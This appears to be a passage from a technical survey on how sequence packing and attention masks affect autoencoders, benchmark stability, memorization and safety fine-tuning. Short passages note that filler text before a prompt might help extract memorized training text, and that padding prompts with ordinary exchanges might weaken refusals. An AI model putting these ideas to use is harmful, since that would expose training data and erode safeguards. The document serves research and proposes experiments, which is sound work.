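A user first needs to know what text the autoencoder was trained on and how the pipeline arranged it. For autoencoders trained with SAELens, a file named cfg.json records the training settings, including the dataset and the context length. If the pipeline used an already tokenized dataset, how its documents were joined may be recorded only with the dataset. A long context and a separator between documents suggest packing, and the user should then check for a mask that blocks attention between documents instead of assuming there was one.

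The autoencoders by He and colleagues never trained on start or end tokens, and those that Lieberum and colleagues made for the instruct model never trained on the markers that open the user's turn. Their reconstructions at these positions may therefore be poor for reasons unrelated to packing. This can affect safety research, because in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat the features most closely related to refusal are active on the chat markers at the end of a harmful request.

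Finally, a user can run the autoencoder on a few hundred conversations of the kind they want to study, one conversation per sequence, and measure the reconstruction error, the number of active features and the change in the model's predictions. Counting special tokens separately keeps a few very large activations from dominating the average. Repeating the run with unrelated text in front of each conversation shows how much each feature depends on that text.

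## How packing affects test scores and other measurements

Unrelated text in the context also affects measurements of the model. Two evaluators can get different results from the same weights if they put different text before the document, question or passage they are testing.

### Losses under different masks

A training log records the loss under the run's own mask. With an intra-document mask, this is the loss on each document alone. With only a causal mask, it is the loss on each document given any documents packed before it in the sequence. Because the two losses are measured with different context, comparing them doesn't show which model is better.

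The numbers in this example are invented. A trained model has a loss of 2.60 on documents it processes alone. Unrelated text before a document raises the loss by 0.04, and closely related text lowers it by 0.10. An evaluator packs four documents of equal length into each validation sequence, so the first document has nothing before it. The model's weights are the same in every row.

| Text visible before the last three documents | Loss on the first document | Loss on the other three | Average loss | Perplexity |
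|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intra-document mask) | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.600 | 13.5 |
| Unrelated documents | 2.60 | 2.64 | 2.630 | 13.9 |
| Related documents | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.525 | 12.5 |

The last two rows differ by 0.105, although the model is the same. That difference is larger than the improvement of about 0.09 per token that Zhao and colleagues found from the mask at 8K. A run that packs related documents with open attention will report a loss that makes the model look better than it is, because neighboring documents supply hints that a user's prompt will lack. Similarly, the identical loss curves in Hugging Face's masked and unmasked runs do not prove that the two models were equally good on single documents.

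The measured loss also depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose the first token of a 400-token document has a loss of 8 and the rest average 2.60. Counting the first token raises the document's average to 2.6135, so a pipeline that omits first tokens will report a slightly lower loss for the same model.

Small differences in loss can grow when researchers convert them into other quantities. Kim and colleagues estimate how much extra data an improvement is worth from a formula fitted to earlier models, which they had trained with masking, while their new models used open attention. They expect this to matter little because the estimate depends only on two constants of the formula:

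data efficiency = [(L₀ − 1.89) / (L₁ − 1.89)]^(1/0.23)

L₀ is the baseline's loss and L₁ is the new model's. Rounded losses of 3.55 and 3.41 give a result of 1.47. If a different validation format lowered only L₁ by 0.02, the result would be 1.55. An equal shift in both losses would mostly cancel out.

### Answers that flip while the average holds

An average benchmark score can hide the effect of irrelevant text, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed meaningless text in front of questions from four benchmarks. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed those that are common in English, and joined the rest into ten passages of 10,000 tokens. They put each passage in its own message between the system instructions and the question. The models answered every question 20 times without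 a passage and twice with each of the ten.

Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i when a passage is present. The average of Δᵢ is the change in the benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues also report the instability, which ignores the direction of each change:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Another measure is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Both measures would be above zero by chance even if the passages had no effect, so the researchers estimated this chance level and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, this correction lowered the instability from 4.6 to 2.4 points. The table shows corrected results on MMLU-Pro for five models that did little or no reasoning before answering.

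| Model | Accuracy without a passage (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Average drop in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score barely changed, but its accuracy on the worst-hit questions fell by 15.9 points. Averages changed more in other cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

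Different models change their answers on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, while the correlation between two halves of the same model's answers averaged 0.73, so noise cannot explain the lack of agreement between models. Evaluators therefore cannot solve the problem by removing the same set of fragile questions for every model.

Even ten tokens of made-up words caused some instability. In GPT-5.4, earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark caused more instability than web pages, random tokens or made-up words did. Reasoning reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

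### Olmo 3 through its training stages

Zhang and colleagues also tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, with passages of 1,000 tokens. They measured the probability of the correct letter instead of sampling answers, so these results need no correction for sampling noise.

Instability emerged during pretraining as accuracy improved. It rose sharply early in midtraining, a later training stage that uses selected data, and then settled at a lower level. Supervised fine-tuning changed accuracy only modestly but raised instability substantially. The next stage, which trains on preferences between responses, raised both accuracy and instability.

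The training data also seems to matter. Three midtraining runs started from the same checkpoint, which had an instability of 5.0 points. Instability rose to 5.2 points with mathematics and code, 6.5 with question-answering data, and 6.9 with the final mixture.

Olmo 3's main stages apparently allowed attention across documents, but this study cannot show that packing caused the instability, because it includes no masked version of the model. DeepSeek pretrained V4 with a mask, and that model's answers flip too. The test also differs from packed training. For checkpoints without a chat format, the researchers used a plain template with no end-of-document token between the passage and the question, so a model that had learned to ignore text before that token could not apply what it had learned. A direct test would train two copies of Olmo 3 that differ only in the mask, then measure instability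 with and without the end-of-document token.

### Words that carry over from earlier text

Some flips may occur because models tend to reuse earlier words. *Llama See, Llama Do* calls this contextual entrainment. A token becomes more likely once it has appeared in the prompt, even if it is irrelevant. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) give the example of a prompt that states that the capital of Japan is Tokyo and then asks for the capital of China. The statement about Japan is true but irrelevant, and it can make "Tokyo" a more likely answer.

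Zheng and Shi tested Llama 3.1 8B on 2,280 prompts of this kind, covering 19 types of relation. They measured the model's margin, which is its raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the distractor. In 76% of the prompts, the model favored the correct answer without the extra sentence, and adding the sentence reduced the margin by at least 0.5. The average reduction in these cases was 3.86, which divides the odds of "Beijing" over "Tokyo" by about 47. This average excludes the prompts with little or no effect, and a smaller margin does not always produce a wrong answer.

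The researchers then searched for attention heads that cause the effect. Switching off 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, chosen using a mixture of relations, restored 146% of the lost margin on average, so the model ended up favoring the correct answer more than it had originally. Switching off heads chosen for one relation at a time restored 140%, and the separate searches often found the same heads. Much of the copying therefore seems to use a mechanism shared across relations.

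Meta pretrained the Llama 3 models with an intra-document mask, so entrainment does not require attention across documents in pretraining. Reusing earlier words is often useful within a single document, where names and terms recur. Attention across documents could still strengthen or weaken entrainment, but Zheng and Shi did not compare models trained with different masks. Entrainment cannot easily explain all the flips that Zhang and colleagues found, since the made-up words in their tests rarely overlap with the answers.

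### Few-shot prompts and their separators

A few-shot prompt gives a model several solved examples before the question it must answer. Like a packed sequence, it strings short independent texts together. If five examples and a question all have the same length, about 83% of the attention pairs connect tokens in different items. Unlike in a packed sequence, the model should use the earlier items, so the marker between them matters.

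In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters between the examples in the prompt and changed nothing else. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU for instruct models from 2024.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Mean of all 30 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (newline) | 33.7 (ampersand) | 39.8 | 3.7 |
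| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 30.8 (question mark) | 43.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 41.5 (hash) | 49.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 64.2 (closing parenthesis) | 73.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (at sign) | 33.0 (question mark) | 69.3 | 8.8 |

The researchers could put any of the models they ranked in first place by choosing the separator character. Most separators gave scores much closer to the mean than the best and worst did, so the gap between those two is larger than the usual effect. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the outlier was the newline, a very common choice, which scored 12 points above the mean.

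Part of the problem seems to be that the models don't detect where each example ends. When the prompt specified the character separating the examples, Qwen2.5 7B's mean score rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. In a task where Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a word in a list, using a newline instead of a space increased attention to the relevant entry by 25%.

Su and colleagues did not vary how the models' training data was packed, and they did not use an end-of-document token between examples. Their results show that separators affect scores, but do not show that packing is the reason.

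### A missing beginning-of-sequence token

A beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) matters mainly when testing differs from training. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) compares models trained with and without one. Average accuracy across six tests was 51.2% with the token and 51.4% without it. After five times as much training, the averages were 58.1% and 58.2%, so neither choice has a clear advantage.

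Removing a BOS token that the model depends on is far more harmful. In the experiments by Barbero and colleagues described earlier, removing BOS raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 when it had always come first in the training window, and barely changed the loss otherwise. Benchmark scores would presumably collapse too in the first case, though the researchers measured only loss. An evaluator who omits BOS may therefore see no effect on one model but wrongly conclude that another is very weak.

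### Recall depends on position

Researchers usually test memorization by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues found in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) that the result depends on where the passage appeared in the training window. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of them from public-domain books. Each book excerpt filled an 8,192-token window, and different groups of 500 excerpts appeared between 1 and 128 times.

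The researchers usually prompted a model with 500 tokens and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original continuation. Their main measure, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, divided by the length of the original. The words don't have to be adjacent. Unrelated passages score about 0.18.

Recall was strongest when the prompt came from the very start of the window and fell sharply when it came from further in. Given the first 50 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 perfectly for 248 of the 500 excerpts it had seen 128 times. In one example, the smallest model produced only a few correct words when the prompt started 128 tokens in. Longer prompts helped, but never fully made up for starting later. The 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion-parameter one when the prompt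 started 64 or 128 tokens in.

The opening text itself seems to cue recall. When Xu and colleagues trained a model that could not attend to the beginning-of-document token, recall from the start of the window hardly changed.

In another experiment, which resembles random packing, the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with text from randomly chosen books, without a separator. The table compares recall of passages that appeared 128 times.

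| Position of the passage in training | Rouge-L, 1B | Rouge-L, 8B | Perplexity, 1B | Perplexity, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the window | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| After 4,000 tokens from other books | 0.181 | 0.181 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

When other text preceded the passages during training, word-for-word recall of them was no better than chance similarity. But the larger model had learned a lot about them. Its perplexity was 3.6 on these passages, compared with 82 on a different group that had appeared only once. Perplexity can reveal this learning because the test supplies the true text at every step. When the model generates freely, one early mistake can cause the rest of its output to differ from the passage.

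Xu and colleagues propose moving sensitive text deeper into the context window to prevent its extraction. They vary the prompt's length and its starting point within the passage, but do not test prompts with other text in front of them. In training, the passage always had 4,000 tokens before it, so an attacker who put filler text before the prompt might recover more of the passage.

These results suggest how packing could affect memorization, though Xu and colleagues did not test an intra-document mask. Without the mask, a document at the start of a context window should be easier to extract than one in the middle. With the mask, every document starts with no earlier text to attend to, so the opening of any document might become a strong cue, which could make word-for-word recall easier.

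### What a single probe can miss

Most earlier tests of memorization used prompts from the beginnings of documents. If those documents also began at the start of the training window, the tests measure recall where it is strongest and provide little information about later passages. If packing put the documents elsewhere in the window, the tests may miss text that the model has learned. A low score from one starting point is therefore weak evidence that a passage cannot be extracted.

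A training method that limits memorization may reduce this dependence on position. *Apertus* (2025) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with Goldfish loss, which excludes the same selected tokens from the loss each time a passage appears. The models' recall of passages stayed near the level of unrelated text, however often the passages had appeared, but the passages with the most overlap still varied with the starting point.

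The text before the prompt also matters. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three instruct models on 50,000 passages of web text. They measured the probability of the next 32 tokens with the prompt alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability exceeded about one in nine million, high enough that an attacker could extract the text with several million attempts.

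Most extractable passages stayed extractable in all three conditions, especially with longer prompts. Passages near the threshold changed status in both directions, but context made more passages unextractable than extractable. For Llama 3 8B with 32-token prompts, adding an unrelated document changed the log-probability by a median of −0.34, and replacing that document with a related one produced a median change of −1.24. With 128-token prompts, both medians were close to zero. As with benchmark questions, individual results can change without changing the total.

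The length of the tested passage can reverse a comparison between training methods, as von Arx and Dieudonné found in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026). Models trained to fill in missing text more often recovered short or partial matches, while those trained only from left to right more often assigned high confidence to long exact continuations.

### What an evaluator should report

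Anyone who wants to interpret or repeat these measurements needs to know exactly what the model could attend to. An evaluator should report:

- the mask used in training and in the test, and which tokens count towards the loss
- the exact separator between documents or examples, and whether the prompt explains it
- whether the input starts with a BOS token, and whether training inputs always did
- the text in front of the tested item, its length, and where in the original document a memorization prompt begins

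An evaluator comparing two models trained with different masks should score each model with and without unrelated text before the test document. This also addresses the objection that single-document scoring favors masked models. Few-shot tests should use several different separators, and memorization tests should use several starting points. For tests with added context, results for each question are more informative than an average alone, provided the evaluator repeats each question enough times to tell real changes in the answer from chance.

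## Packing in fine-tuning and safety training

Supervised fine-tuning turns a base model into an instruct model by training it on example conversations. Most of these are much shorter than a training sequence, so developers pack them as they pack documents. NVIDIA's *Sequence Packing and Dynamic Batching* estimates that without packing, padding can waste 50% to 70% of the computation.

The pipeline writes each conversation in a chat format, with special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn ends, then joins conversations until the sequence is full. Usually only the assistant's replies count towards the loss, and the system instructions and user messages serve as context. This removes one leak described earlier, because the first token of a conversation no longer counts towards the loss. But without an attention mask that separates conversations, a reply can still attend to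 earlier ones in the sequence.

Contamination could matter more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Fine-tuning sets are small, so chance links between neighboring conversations are less likely to average out. Training also makes several passes over the data, and a pipeline that packs only once repeats the same neighbors on every pass, which damaged recall in experiments by Prato and colleagues. A deployed conversation also has no unrelated conversation before it, but with ten conversations per pack, only one in ten is trained that way. The same mismatch motivated the FAST method for sparse autoencoders.

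However, fine-tuning starts from a model that has read a huge amount of text. If pretraining allowed attention across documents, the model may already have learned to ignore whatever precedes a separator.

### Packing compared with padding

In *Packing Analysis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on four sets of conversations, with sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. Random packing joined all conversations into one stream and cut it at fixed intervals, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. Greedy packing sorted conversations by length and fitted whole ones together. The paper describes no mask between conversations; an end token separates them. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions.

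| Conversations | Model | Padding | Random packing | Greedy packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69,000 | 8B | 49.6 | 49.5 | 50.6 |
| 69,000 | 70B | 61.5 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| 326,000 | 8B | 46.7 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| 326,000 | 70B | 62.0 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| 652,000 | 8B | 49.0 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| 652,000 | 70B | 62.6 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 1.2 million | 8B | 54.3 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| 1.2 million | 70B | 66.1 | 67.3 | 67.5 |

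Packing did not visibly lower these averages, and it cut the longest run from 51 hours to about 8. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the more varied contexts that packing creates, but batches with more conversations could explain the gain equally well. For each model size, the padded and packed runs used the same number of sequences per update, and a packed sequence held roughly three to six conversations. The packed models therefore made far fewer updates, each averaged over more conversations. On the smallest dataset, where the 70B model gained most, it made 2,943 updates with padding and 1,092 with random packing.

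Greedy packing beat random packing in seven of the eight rows. Both methods allowed conversations to share a sequence, so the difference probably comes mostly from greedy packing keeping conversations whole.

Wang and colleagues did find harm in one further experiment, in which they trained the 8B model on 200,000 single-turn conversations, each with one question and one answer. Training with packing led to a much lower score than training with padding on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, when the prompt included four solved examples. The score recovered when between one in 40 and one in 20 of the training conversations were multi-turn. This fits the earlier argument that packed training teaches a model to ignore text it needs when learning from examples. In the paper's notation, the same end token separates turns and conversations, so an unrelated conversation can look like an earlier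 turn of the current one. If these apparent turns never help, the model learns not to use earlier turns. The effect did not appear with another set of 200,000 single-turn conversations, and the researchers tentatively attribute its absence to data quality.

### Masked and open packing compared

*Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on masking. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters separately on three datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), programming tasks (CodeAlpaca) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They ran each experiment five times and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights.

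They also tested Threshold Filtering Packing (TFP), which packs related conversations together without a mask. TFP orders the dataset much as *In-context Pretraining* does, moving each time to the nearest unused instruction, but it skips any instruction too close to the last few so that the model cannot simply repeat a recent answer.

In the table, the Alpaca score is the share of responses that a judge model preferred to GPT-3.5's. The other two scores are percentages of problems solved.

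| Model | Test | Padding | Random packing, open | Random packing, masked | TFP, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 48.2 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Programming | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics | 26.2 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Programming | 38.4 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 61.8 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
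| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 62.9 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Programming | 35.4 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 |

The mask raised scores by 0 to 1.1 points, about 0.4 on average. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Each model trained on one dataset at a time, so a mathematics problem only followed other mathematics problems. The mask might matter more with a mixed dataset, which would put less similar conversations together.

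TFP beat masked random packing by an average of 3.7 points. The mathematics test put four solved problems in the prompt, which suits a model trained with related problems in its context, but scores also improved on the programming test, which gave no examples. Dong and colleagues did not test TFP with a mask, so some of its gain could come from which conversations share a training update rather than from attention between them.

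Packing each instruction with its nearest neighbors usually gave lower scores than random packing, even though it grouped related examples. It also repeated popular instructions across packs, with one appearing in 94. On Alpaca, Mistral 7B scored 55.3 with this method.

The mask had larger effects on classification. Llama 3 8B learned to label online comments as toxic or not and, in separate runs, to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows accuracy in percent.

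| Task | Examples in the prompt | Padding | Random packing, open | Random packing, masked | TFP, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0 | 84 | 78 | 84 | 87 |
| Toxic comments | 4 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 77 |
| Toxic comments | 32 | 73 | 74 | 72 | 81 |
| Income | 0 | 78 | 76 | 78 | 80 |
| Income | 4 | 67 | 50 | 65 | 81 |
| Income | 32 | 54 | 50 | 56 | 78 |

Without examples in the prompt, open random packing lowered accuracy on toxic comments by 6 points. The standard deviation across runs was at most 2 points, so the drop is probably real. With examples, open random packing gave higher accuracy, but the differences could be due to chance.

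On the income task, four examples reduced the openly packed model's accuracy from 76% to 50%, apparently because it gave the same answer for everyone. If the model had only learned to ignore the examples, its accuracy would have stayed near 76%. So open packing must have changed how this model responds to earlier text in some other way.

### What deliberate context teaches

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers deliberately put other examples in the training context. They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into four languages, placing up to five solved translations before the sentence to be translated. Only the final translation counted towards the loss. They also ran smaller experiments on database queries and on turning requests into a formal notation.

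The effect depended on how the researchers chose the examples:

- Random examples produced a model that gained little from a closely related example in its prompt. When such an example was available, the model did worse than one fine-tuned with no examples at all.
- Similar examples produced a model that used related examples well but was usually weaker when the prompt contained none. It was also more inclined to copy.

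Malu and colleagues measured copying by shuffling the translations in the prompt so that each was paired with the wrong sentence, then checking whether the model still reproduced one. This is a stress test, since no real prompt has its translations mismatched in this way. Mixing random and similar examples, both across the training set and within single prompts, gave good results over the whole range.

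Random packing is the closest accidental equivalent to using random examples, and nearest-neighbor packing is the closest to using similar ones. This parallel would explain the loss on MATH in single-turn training, and copying may partly explain why nearest-neighbor packing did badly. TFP's rule against near-duplicates has much the same purpose as the mixture.

But accidental packing differs from this training in several ways. The examples in *Contrast Matters* always came from the same task as the target, whereas a packed conversation can follow one on any subject. In a pack, the replies in every conversation count towards the loss, including those in the first, which has no earlier conversation as context. A pack may also contain a distinct marker between conversations, which the model can use to ignore unrelated conversations without ignoring examples in a prompt. The experiments therefore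 show what a model can learn from irrelevant context, but not how much of this it learns from ordinary packing.

### What developers and training libraries do

Developers may treat pretraining and fine-tuning differently. For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek allowed attention across documents in pretraining but masked it between samples in fine-tuning. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report packing conversations into 131,072-token sequences while preserving their boundaries in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*.

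Most people who fine-tune a model use a public library, so its defaults matter. In version 1.12 of TRL, a widely used fine-tuning library, packing is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*. If a user turns it on, the default strategy fits whole conversations together and activates a mode that tracks where each one begins. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* warns that without FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel, this mode can let samples contaminate one another. It also describes an optional strategy, "wrapped", that cuts one continuous stream into blocks and may mix unrelated examples.

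Other libraries also separate samples. PyTorch documents that its torchtune library masks packed samples automatically, and Unsloth describes its packing as "uncontaminated" and switches it on for every run. IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention* presents packing that keeps samples separate as a new feature of Hugging Face's Transformers library, so models fine-tuned with packing before then may have used open attention.

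A default can also fail silently. Hugging Face's *Padding-free training* explains that if the boundary information is missing, the kernels treat the whole batch as one sequence and raise no error or warning. NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel library guards against a related mistake. According to *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.packed_sequence*, the code that builds one of its masks stops with an error if the recorded lengths do not add up, because the model would otherwise silently train on the wrong context.

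The risk is greater in models that use linear attention. Linear-attention layers keep a running summary of all earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with every other, so the software has to reset the summary at each boundary between conversations. The original code for these layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did not reset it for packed sequences, according to *Padding-Free 训练* ("Padding-free training"), a guide to Twinkle, another training library. Information from one conversation could therefore flow into the next even if the model's ordinary attention layers kept them apart. Twinkle includes a patch for the fault, but the guide does not measure any resulting harm.

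A developer can use the replacement test described earlier to check whether a pipeline keeps packed conversations separate. If it does, replacing the first of two packed conversations should not change the model's predictions on the second beyond rounding error.

### How often refusals share a pack

Safety training often includes conversations in which the assistant refuses a user's harmful request. No published study appears to compare refusals, or any other safety behavior, after fine-tuning with and without a mask. The claims about safety below are therefore inferences.

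Refusals usually make up a small part of the data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, cite earlier work in which about 5% was enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Suppose 5% of conversations are refusals, each pack holds ten conversations, and the order is random. The chance that a pack contains at least one refusal is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

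The conversation in position i follows at least one refusal with probability 1 − 0.95^(i − 1). This probability is zero for the first conversation and 37% for the tenth, and it averages about 20% across the pack. One refusal in ten is in the first position, so the other 90% follow another conversation. The table shows how these figures change with pack size.

| Conversations per pack | Packs with a refusal | Conversations that follow a refusal | Refusals that are not first |
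|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| 30 | 79% | 48% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% | 99% |

If conversations stay short, longer sequences considerably increase exposure to unrelated conversations. With an intra-document mask, the model trains on every refusal as if its conversation were the only one in the sequence, whatever its position.

### How this could affect safety

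A model might learn to refuse partly in response to cues that exist only in packed sequences. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 refusals. If each packed sequence held ten conversations, only about 100 of the refusals would come first in a sequence on each pass through the data. Even if the pipeline repacked the data at random before each pass, 73% of the refusals would never have come first after three passes. The model could then refuse less reliably in a new chat, where no other conversation comes first.

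A refusal in one conversation could also make the model more likely to refuse in the next. With random packing, an earlier refusal gives no information about whether the next request is harmful, but it can if the pipeline leaves the safety data in one block or packs related conversations together. If refusals make up 5% of all conversations but half of those directly after a refusal, a preceding refusal multiplies the odds that refusing is correct by 19. If the model would otherwise refuse a borderline question with a probability of 10%, the optimal prediction after a refusal rises to 68%.

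Conversely, with the same numbers, an ordinary answer just before a request roughly halves the odds of refusal, which would lower a 90% chance of refusing a harmful request to about 82%. If this effect carried over to the turns of a single chat, one refusal could make later refusals of harmless questions more likely, and an attacker could weaken refusals by filling a prompt with ordinary exchanges.

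A model that learns to ignore earlier conversations might also ignore earlier turns of the current one. This matters when a user reveals a harmful purpose at the start of a chat and later asks a question that looks innocent by itself. The MATH result gives some reason to worry about single-turn training data, but it also suggests that a modest share of multi-turn conversations could prevent the problem.

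There are good reasons to expect small effects. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, masking changed most general scores by less than a point. A harmful request is usually a much stronger cue than the text before it, and even 100 refusals that each come first in their sequence may be enough to teach the model to refuse in a new chat. Many current pipelines also separate conversations. The 6-point loss on toxic comments suggests larger effects, because recognizing toxic text resembles recognizing a harmful request, but labeling text is a different task from refusing.

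### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test the mask's effect directly by fine-tuning the same base model twice on the data used by Lu and colleagues, with the same packs in the same order, once with the mask and once without. This would keep the number of updates constant, which *Packing Analysis* did not do. A second pair of runs could place the refusals close together to test whether refusing spreads when earlier refusals help predict later ones. Repeating the runs with both Llama 3, which Meta pretrained with a mask, and a model pretrained without one would show whether pretraining on unmasked packs offers protection.

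The tests should measure refusals of harmful requests and of harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". Each request should appear in a new chat, after an unrelated conversation, after a refusal and after several ordinary answers. The researchers should present any earlier text both as a separate conversation and as earlier turns of the same chat.

Counting refusals could miss a small shift, so the researchers should also record the probability of starting a refusal. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that the first generated token largely determines whether a response is safe. In one of their own runs, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% during training, although the model kept its general abilities.

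If researchers start from an instruct model instead, they should compare the masked and unmasked runs with each other, not just with the original model. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) shows that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals, so both runs might refuse less often for reasons unrelated to packing.

With 1,000 harmful requests per condition, a drop in refusals from 95% to 92% would be about 2.7 standard errors, and repeating each run with several seeds would show whether the drop is stable. Such runs take little compute. For example, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on packed GSM8K data in about 0.4 hours on two GPUs.

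If the unmasked model refused less often than the masked one in new chats but just as often after an unrelated conversation, its refusals would depend on the packed format. If an earlier refusal affected only the models trained on clustered refusals, shuffling the data well would be enough to fix the problem. If the masked and unmasked models behaved alike in every condition, even with 30 or more conversations per pack, contamination in fine-tuning would matter little for refusals.
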